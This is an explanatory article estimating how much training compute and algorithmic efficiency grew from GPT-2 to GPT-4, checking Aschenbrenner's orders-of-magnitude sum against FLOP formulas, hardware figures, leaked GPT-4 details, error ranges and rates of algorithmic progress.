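# How large was the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in compute and in capability

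## GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and the best-known estimate of the gap

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models that the AI company OpenAI introduced in 2019, 2020 and 2023. A language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and a program can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly picking a probable piece and adding it to the end. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its post introducing GPT-2, OpenAI estimated that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on topics common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and said it could do poorly on technical ones. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. The best-known estimate of the gap between the two models dates from June 2024.

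### The terms

GPT models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. In pretraining, the main training run, the model predicts each next token in a vast body of text, and an optimization procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but awkward to use for most other tasks. OpenAI explained when it launched GPT-4 that a base model can respond to a question in ways that are far from what the user wanted.

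Post-training deals with this problem. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document on the model, explains that after a model has learned to predict the next word, RLHF trains it further towards the outputs that human raters prefer. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on models that have gone through both stages.

A user can also get a base model to do a task without changing its parameters. In few-shot prompting, the user puts several worked examples in the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, then adds a new English sentence for the model to translate. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A model's score depends on which method is used, and the difference can be large enough to matter when comparing models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced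 GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found that the model answered 64.3% of questions correctly on a trivia test zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, each a single addition or multiplication. Because these totals differ by factors of thousands, people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. The base-10 logarithm of a ratio gives its size in OOMs. For example, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, a ratio of about 117, so GPT-3 is about 2.1 OOMs larger. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, or 10 to the power 0.5.

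Multiplying ratios means adding their OOMs, so a threefold increase followed by a hundredfold one is a 300-fold increase, or about 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 OOMs. This scale makes very large uncertainties look small, since "4 to 5 OOMs" covers everything from 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold. The worked example is about model size, not compute. Training compute depends on both the parameter count and the number of tokens the model processes.

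### What OpenAI disclosed about each model

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of decent quality, OpenAI had taken those linked in Reddit posts with at least three points of "karma", the site's approval score. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights (the parameter values, which others would need to run it) because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

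OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019. Its August follow-up post listed versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. (The original post gave the two smallest as 117 and 345 million.) By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it published the full version with its code and weights, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. As a result, anyone can still download GPT-2 and run it on tests that did not exist in 2019. OpenAI gave no figure for training compute in any of these posts, and the numbers in circulation are outside estimates.

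With GPT-3, in May 2020, OpenAI nearly reversed this pattern, describing the training in detail but keeping the weights. Brown and colleagues gave the parameter count, the number of training tokens (300 billion), the type of chip (Nvidia's V100, in a cluster that Microsoft provided) and a table of the training text. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the mix, and the rest came from a larger collection of linked web pages, two sets of books and English Wikipedia. They also charted the training compute and explained how they had calculated it. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, lists Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, as the first downloadable model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that GPT-3 had also passed. Outsiders who wanted to test GPT-3 itself had to use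 OpenAI's paid interface.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are unusually easy to compare because GPT-3 is close to a scaled-up copy of GPT-2. Brown and colleagues kept the same architecture except for one change to the attention pattern, which determines which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next. They describe the rest as a fairly straightforward increase in model size, in the size and variety of the data, and in the length of training. They also trained seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens to measure how performance changed with model size. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a meeting held soon afterwards, where researchers found it remarkable that new abilities appeared merely from a larger model and more data.

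Much less is known about GPT-3.5. In March 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model a year earlier as a "test run" of a rebuilt training system, which places the training in early 2022. Beyond that, the company published mostly test scores, largely for comparison with GPT-4's, and gave neither a parameter count nor a figure for training compute. The name also covers more than one model, since OpenAI's comparisons include three successive versions of ChatGPT, all built on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 matters here because it is the baseline in the exam results that OpenAI published for GPT-4. Those results are the most famous evidence of how good GPT-4 was, but they include neither GPT-2 nor the original GPT-3, so they don't measure the jump from GPT-2.

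OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but says in the system card that training finished in August 2022 and that it then spent about six months on alignment work. This matters for estimates that multiply a yearly rate of progress by a number of years. GPT-2 and GPT-4 were announced four years apart, but the methods used in GPT-4's pretraining run can be no newer than 2022.

OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-4. It said that the model is a Transformer (the neural network design that all the GPT models share), that the training data included public and licensed material, and that RLHF followed the initial training. Citing competition and safety, it gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", dataset or training method. A chart in the technical report plots prediction error against training compute for GPT-4 and smaller models,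 but on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1. The chart shows that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's error from models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less, but not how many FLOP any of the models used.

Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the software company Nomic AI, who said that the 98-page GPT-4 paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. That was slightly too strong. *OpenAI*, an item-by-item scorecard of GPT-4's transparency by the Stanford research center CRFM, credits the company with describing how it filtered erotic text out of the pretraining data, though this reveals little about the rest of the dataset.

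OpenAI did publish a great deal about GPT-4's behavior, including scores on dozens of exams and benchmarks, the results of adversarial testing, and a list of weaknesses such as inventing facts and being unable to learn from experience. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, treats this combination as a model for later releases across the industry. Both judgments are reasonable, because OpenAI was fairly open about what GPT-4 could do and nearly silent about what it had taken to make it. GPT-2's capabilities are also better documented than its inputs, because its weights are public. GPT-3 is the only one of the three whose inputs OpenAI documented well.

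### Aschenbrenner's sum

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he tried to "count the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) of progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which he sorted into three kinds.

Aschenbrenner took his figures for physical compute, the FLOP that OpenAI's chips carried out, from Epoch AI. Epoch estimated about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner put the increase at roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude.

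He then added algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less compute a newer training method needs to match the performance of an older one. A method that needs a tenth of the compute has gained 1 OOM, so a run of 10^24 FLOP with it counts as 10^25 FLOP with the old one. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date, here that of GPT-2. Aschenbrenner judged from public information that the gain was 1 to 2 OOMs, and the lower figure allows for GPT-4's training having finished early.

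| Component | OOMs | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | about 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 10 to 100 |
| Effective compute (sum of the two) | 4.5 to 6 | about 30,000 to 1,000,000 |
| "Unhobbling" | counted separately | none given |

The total adds the low ends of the physical compute and efficiency estimates together, then does the same with the high ends. Its high end is about thirty times its low end, a range of 1.5 OOMs. Physical compute contributes half an OOM to that range. Efficiency, which nobody outside the laboratories can observe directly, contributes a full OOM, or two-thirds of the range.

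Aschenbrenner's total leaves out a third kind of progress, which he calls "unhobbling". It covers changes that get more use out of a model without improving the base model, such as RLHF, prompting the model to reason step by step, access to tools such as a web browser, and software that organizes its work into stages. He thought these gains were of roughly similar magnitude to the others but hard to place on the same scale. His 4.5 to 6 OOMs therefore describe base models, but most people used GPT-4 as a post-trained assistant, so the total doesn't include some of what impressed them. How much post-training added depends on the task. OpenAI found that the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. On a test of resisting common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came with RLHF. *Multimodal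 Foundation Models* (2023), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, lists instruction-following as one of two new properties that separate GPT-4 from GPT-3, and instruction-following is largely a product of post-training.

Aschenbrenner used the total to forecast the next jump. He argued that between GPT-2 and GPT-4, models had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's on about 5 OOMs of effective compute, and that they "predictably, reliably get better" with each further OOM. He therefore expected another 100,000-fold increase to bring another jump of the same size within four years of GPT-4, by the end of 2027. His best guess for those four years was about 5 OOMs, with a range of 3 to 6, and he warned that the error bars were large. At the low end of that range, the second jump would be much smaller than the first, even by his own measure.

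### Two questions about one gap

Aschenbrenner's sum estimates the increase in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which combines the growth in FLOP with improvements in how efficiently the methods used them. His comparison to schoolchildren is about the increase in ability, which includes how much better GPT-4 predicts text, answers exam questions, completes long tasks or writes prose that passes for a person's. His argument connects the two through the claim that equal increases in effective compute bring equal jumps in ability, but the sum is not evidence for that claim.

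No single measurement covers both compute and capability. GPT-4's exact training compute, if OpenAI published it, would not show whether the model can pass a chemistry exam, nor can the compute be worked out from an exam score. OpenAI's chart of prediction error against relative compute comes closest to joining the two. But it measures error on OpenAI's own computer code, and its curve runs only through models trained with GPT-4's methodology, so GPT-2, which was trained with older methods, can't be placed on it.

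Effective compute also seems to link compute to capability, because a method counts as more algorithmically efficient only if it reaches the *same performance* with less compute. Someone has to choose how to measure performance, such as by prediction error or a benchmark score, and a different choice can give a different efficiency gain for the same two methods. The second term of Aschenbrenner's sum therefore depends on a judgment about output, even though he counts it as an input.

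## Estimating the physical training compute of each model

Physical compute, the first term in Aschenbrenner's sum, does not depend on the choice of test, and a developer could calculate it almost exactly from its own logs. OpenAI has not published such a figure for GPT-2 or GPT-4, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database of AI models, describes two main methods. One uses the model's size and its training text, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran.

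### Counting operations

When a model reads a token, it multiplies incoming numbers by its parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter therefore costs two FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition. This computation, the forward pass, produces the prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on every parameter and also on every intermediate value that one layer hands to the next. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* builds this 2:1 ratio into its general formula. Two FLOP forward and four backward make six:

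Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens in the training text × passes over the text

The product of the last two terms is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. The rule works well where a developer has published its own total. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of very large training runs from the same group, includes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a later model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. For this model, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, matching the figure in Meta's paper.

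The rule is still an approximation because it misses part of the work in the attention step, where the model draws on earlier tokens. That part involves no parameters and grows with the length of text in view. The missing work comes to about 3% for GPT-3 and 10% for GPT-2, based on Epoch AI's layer-by-layer formulas, which is too little to matter here. Mixture-of-experts models can cause a larger error, because each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. For these models, the rule needs the number of active parameters, which can be far below the total. Some papers also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so copying their figures without converting them gives an error of a factor of two.

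### Counting chips and hours

The hardware method needs four numbers:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many FLOP a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed a real run reaches. It is well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50% for large runs spread over many chips. Peak speed also depends on the number format, since a chip handles 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones. For MedBERT, a medical language model, missing details of this kind left the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

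Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2020 to generate pictures. OpenAI reported training the large version for roughly 2,500 V100-days, where a V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilization the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch had to assume the 16-bit format and the 30% utilization.

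Because utilization is often a guess, Epoch prefers to count operations when it has the information. When both methods are possible, each can check the other. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how Andrej Karpathy retrained the smallest GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens using eight Nvidia A100 chips. Counting operations gives 6 × 124 million × 10 billion, or about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so eight of them could do at most 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP in 90 minutes. The two results agree if the chips ran at 55% of peak, which is plausible for a single machine.

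### GPT-3

GPT-3's training compute is easy to estimate because Brown and colleagues published both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. Six times 175 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which rounds to the 3 × 10^23 in Aschenbrenner's table. The 300 billion figure already includes repeated passes over the data.

Training GPT-3 on the V100 chips that OpenAI used would have taken about 97,000 chip-days at 30% utilization. A cluster of 1,000 chips would have needed more than three months, and one of 10,000 about ten days. The GPT-3 compute figure is probably off by no more than a few percent, so almost all the uncertainty about the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 comes from the estimates for those two models.

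### GPT-2

GPT-2's parameter count is public, and the commonly cited estimate of its training compute is 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so we can work out how many tokens it was trained on. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its 1.5 billion parameters require 9 × 10^9 FLOP per token. Dividing 4 × 10^21 by that gives about 440 billion tokens. This is more than GPT-3 processed, although GPT-3's training text was far larger, so OpenAI must have trained GPT-2 on the same 40 gigabytes of text many times.

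The number of passes GPT-2 made over its training text is not public. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists the number for the main models of the time, including 100 for the original GPT and 40 for Google's BERT. Its entry for GPT-2 is "Not reported (20 or 100)", which it converts to 106 or 530 tokens processed per parameter. Both figures imply that one pass was about 8 billion tokens, or five bytes of text per token. On that basis, 440 billion tokens is about 55 passes, which falls between the two guesses.

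| Passes over the text | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 billion | 1.4 × 10^21 | about 15,000 |
| 55 | 440 billion | 4 × 10^21 | about 5,000 |
| 100 | 800 billion | 7.2 × 10^21 | about 2,900 |

Training compute is proportional to the number of passes over the data, so a fivefold uncertainty in GPT-2's passes makes both its compute and the size of the jump to GPT-4 uncertain by a factor of five, or 0.7 OOMs. Any uncertainty about GPT-4's compute is additional.

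The training hardware helps narrow down the estimate. The model card on the Hugging Face download page for *GPT-2 XL*, the full model, lists 32 TPU v3 chips, which are Google's own AI chips, running for 168 hours. It credits these numbers to a Reddit comment by one of the model's authors. To reach 4 × 10^21 FLOP in that week, each of the 32 devices would have had to average about 210 trillion FLOP per second.

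This is too fast for a single TPU v3 chip. Google rated the four-chip board it rented out at 420 trillion FLOP per second, so one chip peaks at roughly 105 trillion, and 32 chips could have done at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in a week. The word "chips" on the card is therefore probably a mistake for "boards". The usual cost estimate also suggests boards, because it assumes $8 an hour per TPU, which was Google's rate for a whole board. In sharemywin's forum thread *Ask HN*, one comment includes a claim that OpenAI used 256 TPUs, followed by a correction to 32. Each board has eight processor cores, so 256 may be the number of cores on 32 boards.

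With 32 boards at 30 to 50% utilization, GPT-2's compute comes to between 2.4 × 10^21 and 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or 34 to 56 passes. This agrees with the standard figure, which is at the top of the range. Both 20 and 100 passes look unlikely, and 100 would have needed nearly 90% utilization. These estimates all depend on one person's comment about how long the run took.

### GPT-4 and the leak

OpenAI withheld everything that either method needs for GPT-4. The standard estimate, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from Epoch, which roughly estimated the hardware and training time from second-hand reports, according to its documentation. The GPT-4 entry in *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 A100 chips and a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a warning that far less information was available than for most systems in the database.

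The entry also includes a claim, attributed to online sources such as the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, counting two passes over the same text. The text itself would then be about 4.9 trillion words long. OpenAI has not confirmed these numbers.

The chip count and the total are consistent with each other. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s perform 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 6.7 × 10^23 per day. They would reach 2.1 × 10^25 in 31 days at full speed, 62 days at 50% utilization and 104 days at 30%. OpenAI's dates allow enough time for this, since it did a test run of its new training system in early 2022 and finished training GPT-4 that August. If the whole cluster had worked on GPT-4 for five months at 50% utilization, it would have done about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the top of Epoch's interval. A much higher figure would therefore need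 more chips than the leak describes.

Dividing 2.1 × 10^25 by six times the reported 13 trillion tokens gives a rough estimate of 270 billion active parameters per token for GPT-4, against 175 billion for GPT-3. If the leaked details are right, GPT-4's training run used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3's because it processed some 43 times as many tokens, with about 1.5 times as much computation per token. The chip count and the token count are consistent with each other, but both come from unconfirmed reports and could still be wrong.

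For some models whose training compute is undisclosed, Epoch AI uses a third method, which infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the other model's score. When Epoch tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4, Epoch used the reported hardware and training time instead. An estimate derived from GPT-4's abilities would be useless for studying how compute and ability are related, and Epoch recommends leaving such estimates out of that kind of analysis.

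### The ratio in Aschenbrenner's table

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* lists Epoch's estimates with a rounded growth figure beside each. The last column here shows the growth calculated from the FLOP figures.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Growth as he gave it | Growth from the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 4 × 10^21 | | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10^23 | about 2 OOMs | 75x, or 1.9 OOMs |
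| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 | about 1.5 to 2 OOMs | 27x to 133x, or 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs |

Dividing the GPT-4 range by the GPT-2 figure gives an increase of 2,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.3 to 4 OOMs. His text has 3,000 to 10,000 times, probably because of rounding. His growth figures add up to 3.5 to 4 OOMs, and rounding 1.9 up to 2 and 1.4 up to 1.5 raised the low end from 3.3 OOMs to 3.5 (about 3,200 times). With the low end corrected, his total for effective compute would start at 4.3 OOMs (20,000 times) instead of 4.5 (30,000 times). Epoch's central estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 gives a ratio of about 5,000, or 3.7 OOMs.

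About half of this growth, counted in OOMs, happened in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2 was a small run for its time. According to Rahman and colleagues, DeepMind had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017 with its Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, used 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP in 2019, about 17 times as much as GPT-2. OpenAI could therefore make a large jump with GPT-3 partly by training a language model with the kind of compute already used for game-playing systems. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this, calling it an unusual "overhang". He estimates that frontier training compute grows by about 0.5 OOMs a year over the long run, which would have produced 2 OOMs over four years rather than the actual 3.7.

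### How the errors combine

Aschenbrenner's range of 3,000 to 10,000 allows for error in GPT-4 only. He gave GPT-2 a single figure, as if it were exact.

Epoch grades the compute estimates in its database by how far off they might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction (0.5 OOMs), "Likely" within a factor of 10 (1 OOM) and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30 (1.5 OOMs). Epoch treats these ranges as 90% intervals. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, describes the evidence behind each grade. An estimate would be Confident if it came from a lab's own account of its chips and training days, Likely if it came from a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast, and Speculative if it was a best guess from the compute of similarly capable models.

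Dividing one estimate by another means subtracting their OOMs, so an error in either estimate moves the gap by the same number of OOMs. In the worst case, one estimate is too high and the other too low, and the errors add, so 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs become 2 OOMs, a factor of 100. Independent errors often partly cancel, and the usual rule is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. Here that is the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6 OOMs, a factor of 38. The table applies this rule to a central ratio of about 5,000.

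| GPT-2 within | GPT-4 within | Ratio within | GPT-4 as a multiple of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 5x | 1,000 to 27,000 |
| 3x | 10x | 13x | 400 to 69,000 |
| 3x | 31x | 38x | 140 to 200,000 |
| 10x | 31x | 63x | 80 to 330,000 |

The larger error accounts for most of the combined uncertainty. Increasing the error on GPT-2 from 3x to 10x makes less difference than increasing the error on GPT-4 from 10x to 31x, so better information about GPT-2 would barely narrow the ranges in the bottom rows.

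Epoch AI names GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, which puts it in those rows. But Epoch's published interval for GPT-4's compute is much tighter, from about 2.6 times below the central figure to 2.1 times above it. This may be partly because the grade covers a whole entry, including parameters and dataset size, and follows whichever is least certain. The tighter interval seems more reasonable if the chip count is right. A run 31 times larger than the central estimate would have taken 25,000 A100s more than two and a half years at peak speed, and one 31 times smaller would have taken them a single day. The Speculative grade is better understood as covering the chance that the leak is wrong.

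Combining Epoch's interval for GPT-4 with a threefold error for GPT-2 gives a ratio between about 1,200 and 21,000, or 3.1 to 4.3 OOMs. This range is roughly twice as wide, in OOMs, as Aschenbrenner's 3.5 to 4. Even so, if the leak is roughly accurate, GPT-4 almost certainly used more than a thousand times GPT-2's compute.

### What the totals leave out

These estimates cover one successful pretraining run per model. They exclude post-training compute, which Epoch AI records in a separate column when it has a figure, though it has none for GPT-4. They also exclude earlier runs, such as experiments to choose settings, crashed or abandoned runs, and smaller models that OpenAI trained to predict how the full-size model would perform.

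The largest of the seven smaller versions of GPT-3 had 13 billion parameters and was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so it took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is only 7% of the main run's compute, but nearly six times GPT-2's. The GPT-4 chart of prediction error shows that OpenAI trained a series of smaller models for GPT-4 as well. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 "test run" of early 2022 was also substantial, and GPT-4's total does not include it.

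For GPT-2, a commenter in sharemywin's thread suggested multiplying the cost of the final run by 10 or 100 to cover the search for good settings. That is a guess from someone with no inside knowledge, and a hundredfold seems high, but nobody outside OpenAI has a better number. Leaving out this other compute would not affect the ratio if each project had used the same multiple of its final run on everything else, but there is little reason to think they did. A developer can repeat a run that takes a week on 32 boards, while a run that occupies 25,000 chips for months has to work more or less the first time. If OpenAI's research overhead was proportionally larger for GPT-2, the ratio between the whole projects was smaller than the ratio between the final runs.

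### The cost in dollars

The input can also be measured in dollars. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2's training run cost about $43,000, based on 32 TPUs running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Like the FLOP figure, this covers only the final run.

The leaked chip count allows a similar calculation for GPT-4's final run. At 30 to 50% utilization, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes between 37 and 62 million A100-hours. At an assumed bulk rate of $1 to $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost roughly $40 million to $125 million. A remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that this range is about right. Epoch AI reports him saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model of similar estimated compute, cost "a few $10M's to train".

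Dividing by $43,000 gives a cost ratio between about 900 and 2,900, or 2.9 to 3.5 OOMs. OpenAI's spending grew less than its compute, which rose by a factor of about 5,000, because a dollar bought more computation by 2022. A TPU v3 board cost $8 an hour for a peak of 420 trillion FLOP per second, while an A100 on these assumptions cost $1 or $2 an hour for 312 trillion, so each FLOP was three to six times cheaper at peak speed. With equal utilization, the cost ratio is smaller than the compute ratio by exactly that factor.

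The dollar ratio also depends on which costs are included. *Report on frontier model training* puts the total cost of GPT-4 at half a billion dollars, citing leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022, though that spending may have paid for other models as well. Dividing half a billion dollars by the $43,000 cost of GPT-2's final run gives a ratio of more than 11,000, which is unfair because it compares the cost of a whole project with that of a single run. If the whole GPT-2 project cost ten times as much as its final run, the ratio falls to about 1,200.

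The price of a past run also becomes outdated as a measure of what the model is worth. In January 2026 Karpathy reported that he could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 benchmarks for about $73, in three hours on eight newer Nvidia chips. The 600-fold fall in cost since the original run combines cheaper computation with better training methods, and a price per FLOP would reflect only the cheaper computation.

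## Estimating algorithmic efficiency from a yearly rate

Researchers improved their training methods between 2019 and 2022, so a FLOP bought more performance by the time OpenAI trained GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's second term, algorithmic efficiency, puts a number on that improvement. Written as formulas, for two methods that reach the same performance:

Efficiency multiplier = compute the older method needs ÷ compute the newer method needs

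Effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

Measured against GPT-2, GPT-4's effective compute is the number of FLOP that OpenAI would have needed to match GPT-4 with its methods of early 2019. If the efficiency multiplier is 10, the central estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training becomes 2.1 × 10^26 effective FLOP, about 50,000 times what GPT-2 used. Nobody has tried a run that large with the older methods, and it would cost far more than GPT-4 did, so outsiders have to infer the multiplier. They usually estimate a yearly rate of improvement from many published models and compound it over the years between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

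If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of r each year, algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of r^t over t years, or t × log10(r) OOMs. Researchers often report a halving time instead, the number of months it takes for the compute requirement to halve. A halving time of T months corresponds to r = 2^(12/T).

### The precedent in image recognition

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. The compute required had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why the result depends on the performance target. Early models can reach an easy target with some extra compute, so later methods look only modestly better. Early models may never reach a hard target with any amount of compute, in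 which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to better methods.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model to the record of image classifiers and found a halving time of nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* expresses their result as 0.4 OOMs (about 2.5x) a year, with an 80% interval of 0.24 to 0.78 OOMs (1.8x to 6x). *Situational Awareness* cites the same work for a rate of roughly 0.5 OOMs (3.2x) a year. Over four years, this rounding raises the estimated gain from 40x to 100x.

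### The trend for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard test sets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. The results are perplexities, which express a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Most came from about 200 papers, and the team evaluated 25 models itself. The analysis needed each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text, and about 231 models had all four. The main analysis kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 of these.

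Their starting point is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

Error ≈ A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

A larger model shrinks the first term and more text shrinks the second. Ho and colleagues added the date by treating each year of better methods as equivalent to multiplying N by one constant and D by another. They chose the constants that best explain why a newer model makes smaller errors than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, multiplying the two constants gives the yearly growth in effective compute.

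Ho and colleagues' published coefficients imply that better methods acted as though the amount of training text doubled every 9.2 months and the number of parameters doubled every 141 months (about 12 years). Doubling times combine through their reciprocals, so the combined time is 1 ÷ (1/9.2 + 1/141), or about 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, the median from refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median corresponds to growth of 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x, and the interval corresponds to 1.8x to 6.3x.

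The estimate of total progress is more reliable than its split between text and parameters. Neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own, but when one comes out high the other comes out low, so the estimate of their combined effect varies less. The fit also can't separate better algorithms from better training text, so "algorithmic efficiency" here includes both. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

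*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares this result with Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x a year and an estimate of 3x based on falling prices. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price estimate concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

### From the rate to the jump

At 3x a year, algorithmic efficiency improves 81x (1.9 OOMs) in four years and 9x (just under 1 OOM) in two. These figures nearly match Aschenbrenner's range of 1 to 2 OOMs. His high end uses the four years between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-4. For the low end, he reasoned that GPT-3 was a plain scale-up of GPT-2 and that GPT-4's pretraining finished in 2022, which leaves about two years of new methods. He called 1 OOM a conservative lower bound.

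The end date is right, but the start date is more doubtful. OpenAI kept GPT-2's design nearly unchanged for GPT-3, so applying a calendar rate would wrongly give GPT-3 a 3.4x gain for the 15 months between them. But if other researchers found improvements in those months that GPT-3 didn't use, OpenAI could still have put them into GPT-4. The window would then run from February 2019 to August 2022, which is 42 months, or exactly five halvings at Ho's central rate, for a gain of 32x (1.5 OOMs). The two-year window is right only if the field found little worth adopting between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

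Aschenbrenner's range comes from varying the length of the window while holding the rate fixed. This table also varies the rate, using both ends of Ho's interval, and gives OOMs in brackets.

| Window | Halving in 14.3 months | Halving in 8.4 months | 3x a year | Halving in 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3x (0.5) | 7x (0.9) | 9x (0.95) | 40x (1.6) |
| 3.5 years | 8x (0.9) | 32x (1.5) | 47x (1.7) | 650x (2.8) |
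| 4 years | 10x (1.0) | 52x (1.7) | 81x (1.9) | 1,600x (3.2) |

The full range is 0.5 to 3.2 OOMs, nearly three times as wide as Aschenbrenner's. Adding it to the central estimate of 3.7 OOMs for physical compute gives 4.2 to 6.9 OOMs of growth in effective compute, or about 17,000-fold to 8.5 million-fold. The extremes are unlikely, since each combines one end of a 95% interval with the shortest or longest window.

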